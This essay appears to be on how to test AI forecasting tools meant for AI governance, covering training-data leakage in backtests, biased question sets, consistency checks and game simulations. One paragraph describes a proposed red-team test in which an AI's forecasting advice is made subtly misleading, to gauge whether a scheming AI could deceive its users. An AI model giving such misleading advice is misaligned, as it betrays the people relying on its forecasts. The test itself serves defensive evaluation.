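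The models still did much better on the older questions. The instruction removed 48% of their advantage, which seems to have fallen from about 0.13 to about 0.07 in Brier score. The remaining gap is about twice the difference between the best and worst agents on BTF-2.

Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek was slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so a tester who ran only the first comparison would have chosen the wrong model.

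Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the leak. The models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining advantage than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the press covers elections heavily. Questions about famous AI models may be more like the election questions than the business ones.

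Choosing a model with an early enough cut-off is safer, but the stated dates are only approximate. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023 could describe a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November when told that its cut-off was November, though it might have guessed the date from earlier reports. A developer's standing instructions to a model can also leak information. Those for Anthropic's Claude app, whose model had a stated cut-off of November 2024, reportedly included the phrase "semiconductor export restrictions 2025", which would be a useful hint on a question about chip policy.

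Liptay and colleagues ran into this problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which has training data up to January 2026. Its forecasts on BTF-2 appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. So the questions were already unsuitable for a new model by April 2026, about four months after they resolved.

### Pages that changed after their date

Many backtests use an ordinary search engine and restrict the results by date. Paleka and colleagues show that date filtering is unreliable because publishers update pages without changing the date, and old articles can appear beside new headlines or comments.

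METR's page on time horizons is a good AI example because METR keeps revising it. Suppose a backtest is set on 25 February 2026 and asks what horizon METR will show for Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of March. A copy of the page saved in February would show the original figure, but the live page shows the lower, corrected figure and a log entry explaining the change. If the search engine dates the page by when METR first published it, the tool can read the answer.

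The order of search results can also reveal later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and pages about the city's virology institute ranked high. A search for Chinese AI companies in 2023 might similarly put DeepSeek near the top because of what it released in 2025. Even if every page dated from 2023 or earlier, the tool could infer from the ranking that DeepSeek would become important.

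One remedy is to filter later information out of search results and pages, as in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). Filters miss some leaks, and Paleka and colleagues point out that they can also remove too much. If a publisher later corrected an article that had pointed to the wrong outcome, the filter may remove that article, which makes the question easier than it was at the time.

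Saving the pages in advance is better, and FutureSearch built its benchmark, Bench to the Future, this way. But according to *ForecastGym* (2026), Bench to the Future still uses live Google search to rank its saved pages, so their order may reflect later events. ForecastGym instead saves each list of results as the search engine returned it before the question resolved, and replays that list.

The cutoff for saved pages also has to be precise. On the Nigerian strike question, Opus cited a union meeting on 21 October. The union suspended its existing strike on 22 October, so one more day of saved pages would have included very strong evidence against a new strike.

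Saved pages can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that an agent can only find what the benchmark's creators chose to collect. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They couldn't tell whether the pages were missing something important, the question was too hard, or an unlikely event had happened.

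### Questions that give away the answer

A question's wording can reveal that an event took place. Suppose a backtest set on 1 September 2026 includes the question of whether GPT-6.2 Astra will be publicly available by the end of the year. At that time, OpenAI's planned next release was GPT-6.1 Astra. The name GPT-6.2 reveals that there will be a later version, and a tool might infer that something went wrong with GPT-6.1. Using "the next Astra model" instead would make the question fair.

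A question's deadline can reveal the answer even if the wording is neutral. In September 2026, a model scored above 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a question about whether any model would do so by 2030 has already resolved Yes, and a tester looking for resolved questions might include it. But the question couldn't have resolved No before 2030. A tool that can detect it is being backtested in 2026 can therefore infer the answer without any knowledge of mathematics or AI.

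Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions that Halawi and colleagues used in a 2024 paper, and in at least 10% of another dataset. They propose keeping a question only if the tester could by now have confirmed *every* possible answer. In practice, this means choosing questions by their deadline instead of by whether they have resolved.

Questions written from old news can give away their answers. Metaculus cited one backtest, Daily Oracle, as evidence that ageing training data hurts forecasts. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions so specific that nobody would have asked them beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. A question about whether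 an OpenAI agent would gain access to an Australian government portal in June 2026 would have the same problem, because anyone who saw it in a backtest should suspect that the event happened.

### Which past events people remember

A tester can avoid all of these leaks and still produce a misleading set of questions, because people writing about the past tend to choose events that turned out to matter. Someone writing questions today about 2023 would probably include ChatGPT's rivals, the EU's AI Act and the benchmarks that companies still quote. They would probably forget companies that closed, bills that died in committee and benchmarks that nobody uses now.

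This can reverse the ranking of two tools. Suppose legislators introduced 100 AI bills in some past year and passed two. Tool A gives every bill a 2% chance and tool B gives every bill 20%. Years later, a question writer remembers ten of the bills, including both that passed:

| Tool | Brier score on all 100 bills | Brier score on the ten remembered bills |
|---|---|---|
| A (2% for every bill) | 0.020 | 0.192 |
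| B (20% for every bill) | 0.052 | 0.160 |

Tool A is clearly better at forecasting bills, but Tool B scores higher on the backtest. Backtests about benchmarks and companies can go wrong in the same way, by giving higher scores to tools that predict that every new development will be important.

The best way to reduce this bias is to take questions from lists written before the outcomes, such as the 2019 database, Arb's long list and AI Digest's survey. For example, the six questions that Steinhardt's group commissioned in 2021 included forecasts for four benchmarks. On the two best known, MATH and MMLU, forecasters underestimated the first-year scores by an average of 24 percentage points. On the other two, which covered video recognition and resistance to altered images, the forecasts were 2.3 points too low and 3.8 points too high. The average underestimate across all four was about 12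 points, so a tester who remembered only MATH and MMLU would have thought the forecasters underestimated the scores by twice as much as they did.

To get this benefit, the tester has to use every question whose deadline has passed, or a random sample of them, and choose before looking up any answers. Some answers will be hard to find. If nobody kept running a benchmark, there may be no final score, and voiding the question brings back the bias towards things that lasted. The tester should at least report how many questions were voided and what they were about. FutureSearch's benchmark, BTF-2, has a smaller version of this problem. FutureSearch's software wrote the questions before the outcomes, but the researchers later removed 82 of them for reasons such as unclear criteria or bad timing.

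Old question lists also come with old forecasts. In May 2023, people on Manifold began betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. A model trained in 2024 may have read that discussion. Using it would be legitimate, since a person could have read it too, but the tool's score would partly measure the traders' judgement. Paleka and colleagues suggest openly giving the tool the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the tool improves on it. Their concern also applies to some of the disputed claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the papers making those claims rely on backtests, and that many report leakage.

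### Models with strict historical cut-offs

Paleka and colleagues note that only outcomes after a model's release date are guaranteed to be absent from its training data. Under that rule, a model released today can't be tested on any past events. They suggest instead leaving a few months after the stated cut-off. With a two-month buffer, a tester using Claude Opus 4.7 at the end of April 2026 would have had about one month of events to draw on. Cut-offs are also moving closer to release dates, so the usable period is shrinking.

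Forethought's proposal to train models only on data from before a strict cutoff date would solve this. A developer could train one version on text up to the end of 2022, another on text up to the end of 2023, and so on, then test each on events after its cutoff.

The developer has to plan this before training starts. Once a model has learned from 2025 documents, that knowledge is spread through the same weights as everything else it learned, and nobody has shown a reliable way to remove it. Li and colleagues tested only prompts and leave open whether changing the weights directly would work better. To be safe, the developer has to date every document, remove pages edited later, and start a new training run, which could be extremely expensive for a large model.

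Later stages of training can also expose a model to information from after its cut-off. Developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant by training it on example questions and good answers, and if a 2026 model writes those examples, they can contain such information. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided this by taking every answer from documents written before the cut-off. They also built a test for knowledge of later events.

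By late 2026, researchers had built several such models, but mainly for studying history, language or finance. TypewriterLM's training data stops at 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a Classical Chinese model with its own historical cut-off, cites talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that stops at 1930. In finance, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) released a family of instruction-following models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, each trained only on data from before a fixed date. They describe the models' results as a conservative lower bound on how accurately a model can forecast.

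No major AI company seems to have released a leading model in a series of dated versions. The dated models that do exist are much weaker, so a ministry can't use them to find out how good its own tool is. It can still use them to check for leakage, for example by seeing whether a modern model's lead over them is suspiciously large on old questions.

### From 2023–2025 to 2027

Suppose a developer does build such a series, and a ministry gets a clean backtest covering 2023 to 2025. The ministry will be choosing a tool for use in 2027, which will run on a model trained on much later data. The backtest can test only a related model with the same prompts and search methods. If the developer trained both models the same way, the result is still informative, but applying it to the newer model requires an extra assumption.

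The questions will have changed as well. The EU's AI Act became law only in 2024. The cases of AI agents breaking into outside organisations' systems, Anthropic's announcement about automated AI research and OpenAI's broad pause in training all date from 2026. A backtest ending in 2025 would contain little material on any of these.

The BTF-2 results for Opus and Gemini imply that the difference between two tools' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.18 per question. Suppose also that one tool's average lead over another typically changes by 0.02 (an invented figure) between the earlier period and 2027. As a rough estimate, using the same formula as for general and AI questions, the ministry would then learn about as much from 1,417 independent past questions as from 76 new ones asked in 2027. Even an unlimited number of past questions would be equivalent to only 81 new ones. Past questions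 would still be very helpful to a ministry that had no new ones.

AI progress sped up in 2024, which could make the backtest more useful. The ministry could start separate tests in January 2023, January 2024 and January 2025 and look at each result. A tool that always expected rapid progress might do badly at first and very well later. A more valuable tool would expect the slower pace at first and raise its forecasts within a few months of the evidence changing. An average over all three years could hide this difference, which the ministry would need to know about if the pace changed again in 2027.

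Bad results on past questions probably predict future performance better than good results do. If a tool often misread resolution criteria or took company announcements at face value on the 2024 questions, it will probably do the same in 2027 unless its developer has fixed the problem. But a tool could have scored well because it expected a trend to continue and the trend happened to do so.

FutureSearch has some evidence that success on its benchmark carries over to live tournaments over shorter periods. Apart from changes needed to run it as a product, the system that leads the benchmark was also first among 163 bots in Metaculus' summer 2026 tournament when the company wrote about it. The company reported this result itself, and the two tests were only months apart. It treats live tournaments as the final test because a team that keeps improving its tool on the same past questions can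 end up fitting the tool to them.

A ministry that has to choose a tool in mid-2027 could write questions about AI now, save the relevant pages and search results the same day, and resolve the questions in the spring. It would have to wait for the answers only once, and could then test any number of tools in a day. This would work only for models whose training data ended before the questions were written, so the ministry would need to write a new set every few months.

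## What can be scored before the final outcome is known?

A backtest can't score forecasts on questions that nobody can answer until the 2030s, or that people will still dispute then. A tester who wants evidence sooner has to score something related. The main candidates are forecasts of nearer events, predictions of other people's judgements, the logical consistency of a tool's answers, and forecasts about simulated worlds.

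### Proxy questions

A proxy question resolves sooner than the question a tester cares about, and its answer is evidence about the slower one. Finnveden's essay for Forethought explains how results on nearer questions could improve forecasts on slower ones. AI systems can write, answer and resolve huge numbers of questions about the next day's news, so developers can train a forecaster on them until it learns habits that nobody can put into words. Finnveden doesn't expect enough data for such training on forecasts 1 to 12 months ahead, but he does expect enough to compare ways of reasoning. A tester could tell one copy of a model to start from historical frequencies and another to work out what each decision-maker wants, check that each followed its instructions, and see which forecasts better.

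For forecasts more than a year ahead, Finnveden expects no outcomes to train on. People would have to judge the reasoning themselves, guided by what had worked on the shorter questions. He therefore wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. A 100,000-word prompt that improves scores for no visible reason would be much less useful, because nobody could tell whether it would also work for longer forecasts.

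In FutureSearch's results, Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a big institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. A tool could learn from this that announced plans run late, or that they don't happen at all. These lessons lead to the same forecasts for the next three months but very different ones for the next five years. A person can catch a wrong lesson only if it is written in plain language.

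Finnveden also proposes a test for deception, in which a red team makes an AI's advice on questions that resolve in 1–12 months as subtly misleading as it can. If people who rely on the advice make terrible forecasts without noticing anything wrong, he thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about questions that take longer to resolve.

All this requires a lot of questions. FutureSearch's system starts with a "seed", such as a news article or a forecast of a company's revenue. An AI agent searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another adds resolution criteria. Further agents check the drafts, and the system keeps only those rated "great" for quality, "great" for clarity, and "very certainly" resolvable by an AI agent. This process produced the 1,499 questions from 2,500 seeds.

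The company estimates that about 96% of the questions were sound and about 95% of the resolutions were correct, based on 100 questions that an expert checked by hand. Other expert forecasters rated a sample of 149 questions less favorably, rejecting about 8% as ambiguous or flawed and calling another 17% trivial or uninteresting. AI governance might be harder than average for this system because its resolver struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened and to use databases with search forms. Finding out whether a regulator has opened a case against an AI developer could require both. Bosse and colleagues name AI development as a subject for future question sets.

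Bosse and colleagues also tested whether splitting a question into parts improves the forecast. For each of 500 questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. They call the improvement significant, but the forecasts that used subquestions scored better in 94.4% of resamples, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of roughly 0.11. GPT-5 also researched the subquestions two days after the main research, so it may have found newer information.

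The gain came entirely from better calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. Splitting the questions may therefore have corrected the model's confidence without adding much information to its forecasts. A simple statistical adjustment might have had the same effect.

### A slow question in four parts

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether, by the end of 2032, a US federal law will require independent testers to examine the most powerful AI models before release. Here are four questions that would resolve by 30 June 2027, though each still needs full resolution criteria:

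| Question for January to June 2027 | Why it is relevant | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Will a committee in either house of Congress approve a bill with this requirement? | Most laws go through a committee | The bill may die later, or Congress may put the requirement in a defence bill without a separate committee vote |
| Will a US state enact a law with this requirement? | Companies may prefer one federal rule to many state rules | Congress may override the state laws with something weaker |
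| Will Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each release a model together with an outside tester's report on it? | This would show that such testing is practical | Voluntary testing may persuade Congress that a law is unnecessary |
| Will a federal agency publish a draft procedure for these tests? | A law would need a procedure to refer to | The agency may intend it only for voluntary use, or a later administration may withdraw it |

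A serious accident in 2029 could also lead to a law even if all four answers were No.

Scores on these questions don't measure how well a tool estimates the links. Suppose tools A and B both give a committee a 40% chance of approving a bill. A gives the bill a 30% chance of becoming law if the committee approves it and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so its overall forecast is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10%, or 18%. B puts those two chances at 70% and 40%, so its overall forecast is 52%. Both tools will get the same score on the committee question whatever happens, even though B's forecast for the law is almost three times as high as A's.

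A good score on the four questions would show that a tool follows the politics of AI closely. To learn about the links, the ministry could record each tool's conditional forecasts and, every six months, write new questions about the next step. If the committee approves the bill in May, for example, the next set could include a question on whether the full chamber will vote on it by December. This would test the early links fairly soon, but testing the last ones would still take years.

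### Predicting other people's judgements

Some questions have no clear answer even after the deadline. For these, a tester can score a forecaster on how well it predicts what other people will conclude.

Reciprocal scoring lets a tester score forecasts before the outcome is known. The tester randomly divides the forecasters into two groups and scores each person on how close their answer comes to the other group's typical answer. If the forecasters can't coordinate, their best way to predict what careful strangers will conclude may be to study the evidence carefully themselves.

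*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 test by Karger and others, who gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary scoring against the outcome, reciprocal scoring or no scoring. People under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than those without scores. Compared with people under ordinary scoring, they were slightly but not significantly less accurate, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. According to the review, the set-up was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to true reciprocal scoring. A second study used the method on a question whose outcome nobody could observe, so it couldn't test accuracy.

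These results are encouraging for human forecasters, but AI tools can more easily get a good reciprocal score without forecasting accurately. Two tools built on the same model will tend to agree because they make the same mistakes. A tool can also learn what experts usually say about AI and repeat it. On the 2021 question about the MATH benchmark, a tool that repeated the professionals' forecast of 12.7% would have got a perfect reciprocal score, and one that answered 40% would have scored badly, even though 40% was much closer to the actual result of 50.3%.

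The alternative is to have a panel decide the answer after seeing what happened. This removes some of the ambiguity, but the question still can't be scored until then.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, used this method for a question about AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute's report originally presented as a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario.

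The blogger titotal argued that the report had confused three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Someone could give different answers to all three questions without contradicting themselves. In titotal's example, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely to if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should then be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

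LEAP asked the third question and scores it by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid". If the panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, she should answer 35%. If she had the same expectations of the panel but answered 23%, she would believe rapid progress was only about 5% likely. Readers can't tell from the published figure whether experts meant 5%, 23% or something else.

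Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and ended without restating the task. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. A commenter under titotal's post separately objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

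The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question impossible to score. It also argued that the panel as a whole is more trustworthy than any one member. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, gave the example of an expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his peers will say. The institute added that the error had little effect on the report's main findings because they had other support.

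titotal accepted much of this but pointed out that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A better survey would ask for the chance of each scenario directly, and then ask scoreable questions about the panel's votes. That seems right, and it would help with AI tools too. A tool that predicted the 2030 vote well would have shown that it understood both AI progress and how experts would describe it, but not which of the two it understood better.

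A tester could score a tool long before the final outcome is known by having it predict the answers to a LEAP survey before the institute publishes them. A good score would show that the tool can predict expert opinion accurately, which is useful to a ministry that can't afford its own panel, but it would be little evidence of whether the experts are right.

### Consistency checks

A tester can also look for contradictions among a tool's own answers. Suppose a tool gives a 40% chance that Congress will pass an AI testing law by the end of 2027, and a 30% chance that it will do so by the end of 2028. Any law passed by the earlier date has also passed by the later one, so:

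P(by 2028) = P(by 2027) + P(during 2028)

For the tool's numbers to fit, the chance that the law passes during 2028 would have to be −10%.

A trader could make at least 10 cents from this mistake. She buys a ticket from the tool for 30 cents that pays $1 if the law passes by 2028, and sells it a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the law passes by 2027. This puts her 10 cents ahead. If the law passes in 2027, the two payments cancel out. If it passes in 2028, she gains another dollar, and if it passes in neither year, neither ticket pays.

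The contradiction also proves that the tool could have had a better Brier score. Changing both forecasts to 35% lowers the total squared error in every case:

| What happens | Total squared error at 40% and 30% | Total squared error at 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes in 2027 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Law passes in 2028 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Law passes in neither year | 0.250 | 0.245 |

However, the guaranteed improvement is tiny, and the check doesn't show which forecast was wrong. If 40% was right for 2027 and the tool should have given 60% for 2028, changing both to 35% makes the 2027 forecast worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an election example.

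### Do consistent tools forecast better?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests the consistency of forecasts with ten types of check. It measures each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts, using a formula that counts contradictions more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. This weighting is useful for questions about AI catastrophes, where a tool might give 1% in one answer and 3% in another.

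Paleka and colleagues ran forecasters based on eight language models on sets of related questions, and compared how much each forecaster contradicted itself with its Brier score. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as whether conditional probabilities multiply correctly, but weak for others. They then built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had corrected for, but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Training a tool to pass known checks could therefore make those checks much less useful as evidence of accuracy.

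Some later research suggests that these checks might stop separating good tools from bad ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested markets reliably. But Yuan and colleagues found large contradictions when they asked GPT-5.1 related questions separately. Its probabilities for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes should have totaled 100%, but the total was typically off by about 47 percentage points. A tester should therefore ask the questions in separate sessions, so that the tool can't adjust its numbers to fit.

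Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on groups of related questions and revise them together. They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released from May to July 2026. It reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut violations by 82% to 90%. Here are the results for some alternatives, where a negative change is an improvement:

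| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "must total 100%" | Change in violations of nested order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Same, without training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

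The last method made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. Training for consistency made no significant difference to accuracy. In another version, the small model read ten separate answers to the same question instead of answers to related ones, and its Brier score still improved by 8.9%. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from learning to weigh GPT-5.1's reasoning rather than from removing contradictions.

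A consistent tool can still be wrong, because the rules of probability restrict only how its answers fit together. Two tools would both pass the check if one gave the AI testing law an 80% chance by 2027 and 90% by 2028 and the other gave it 5% and 10%, though they can't both be right.

Consistency checks are still valuable for questions that take years to resolve, because they don't need an outcome. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them on questions resolving by or in 2028, and a tester could write similar ones about AI in 2050. A tool that fails these checks badly is hard to use for planning, because its answer depends on which of several related questions an official asks. Passing them is only weak evidence that a tool's forecasts are accurate.

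### Simulated worlds

In a simulated world, the tester can produce the outcome on demand. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60, with maps and tables of each civilisation's history, then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240. The computer plays the game to the end, which gives the answers immediately.

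The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, from 11 worlds. The researchers can also copy a saved game, make one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold, and run both versions. This lets them score forecasts of what would happen with and without a policy.

The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely had average Brier scores (lower is better) on yes-or-no questions ranging from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All nine could read the reports almost perfectly, so the hard part was forecasting. Their average score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead but 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. People may not find forecasting any easier, since ten participants' combined forecasts on 24 numerical questions in a small pilot were about as good as spreading the probability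 evenly.

Simulations can also produce many rare disasters. Lee and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), on models' forecasts of each civilisation's treasury. At the two longest horizons, about half the outcomes fell below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, when only about 10% should have. Finding such a failure in forecasts of real AI accidents would take many years.

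### Does skill in a game carry over?

Across 30 models, rankings on ForecastBench-Sim had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's questions about real data. The correlation was 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.17 (not statistically significant) at 150 turns, and 0.48 at 210 turns. ForecastBench-Sim's overall correlation with Epoch's index of general capability was 0.48, slightly higher than the 0.43 for real-data questions, so the game may mostly measure general capability. The models also range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer systems, and a correlation across such a wide range is little help in judging which of two strong tools is better.

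*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark on the same game, with 475 worlds and newer models. Its overall score tracked real forecasting leaderboards more closely than it tracked general capability, which is better evidence that some forecasting skill carries over. But models that forecast the game well weren't consistently good at inferring hidden facts, such as how aggressive a civilisation was, or at predicting the effects of changes.

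Li and colleagues scored models' predictions of how large an effect would be, with 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for assuming no effect. In the main setting, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3. The models usually predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they changed their forecasts far too much, and by as much after meaningless edits to the game as after real ones. If the same is true outside the game, a ministry should give more weight to a tool's prediction of whether a licensing rule would help than to its prediction of how much.

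There is good reason to doubt that success in Freeciv would carry over to AI governance. Lee and colleagues warn that the game has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, while real opponents adapt. Freeciv also doesn't model companies hiding incidents, rewriting their safety policies or consulting lawyers about what they say. A designer could build a game about AI companies and regulators, but would first have to decide how companies respond to regulation, which is what the ministry wants to find out. A tool would then score well by agreeing with the designer's assumptions.

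### How closely each is tied to real outcomes

From the closest to the most distant, the four seem to rank like this:

1. Proxy questions come first because real events decide the answers, even though they aren't the events the ministry cares about most.
2. Predicting people's judgements comes next if a panel votes after seeing what happened. Reciprocal scoring is much further from reality, since the people on both sides may share the same mistake.
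3. Consistency checks use no outcomes, but a violation does prove that at least one forecast about the real world needs to change.
4. Simulated worlds supply plenty of outcomes, but a forecast can be perfect in the game and have no bearing on any real question.

The order of third and fourth place is debatable. Developers can train a tool to pass consistency checks without making it more accurate, which is harder to do with simulations if the tester keeps generating new worlds. Simulations also deserve more weight when a ministry mainly wants advice about options, because they are the only method here that can score forecasts for the option the government rejects.
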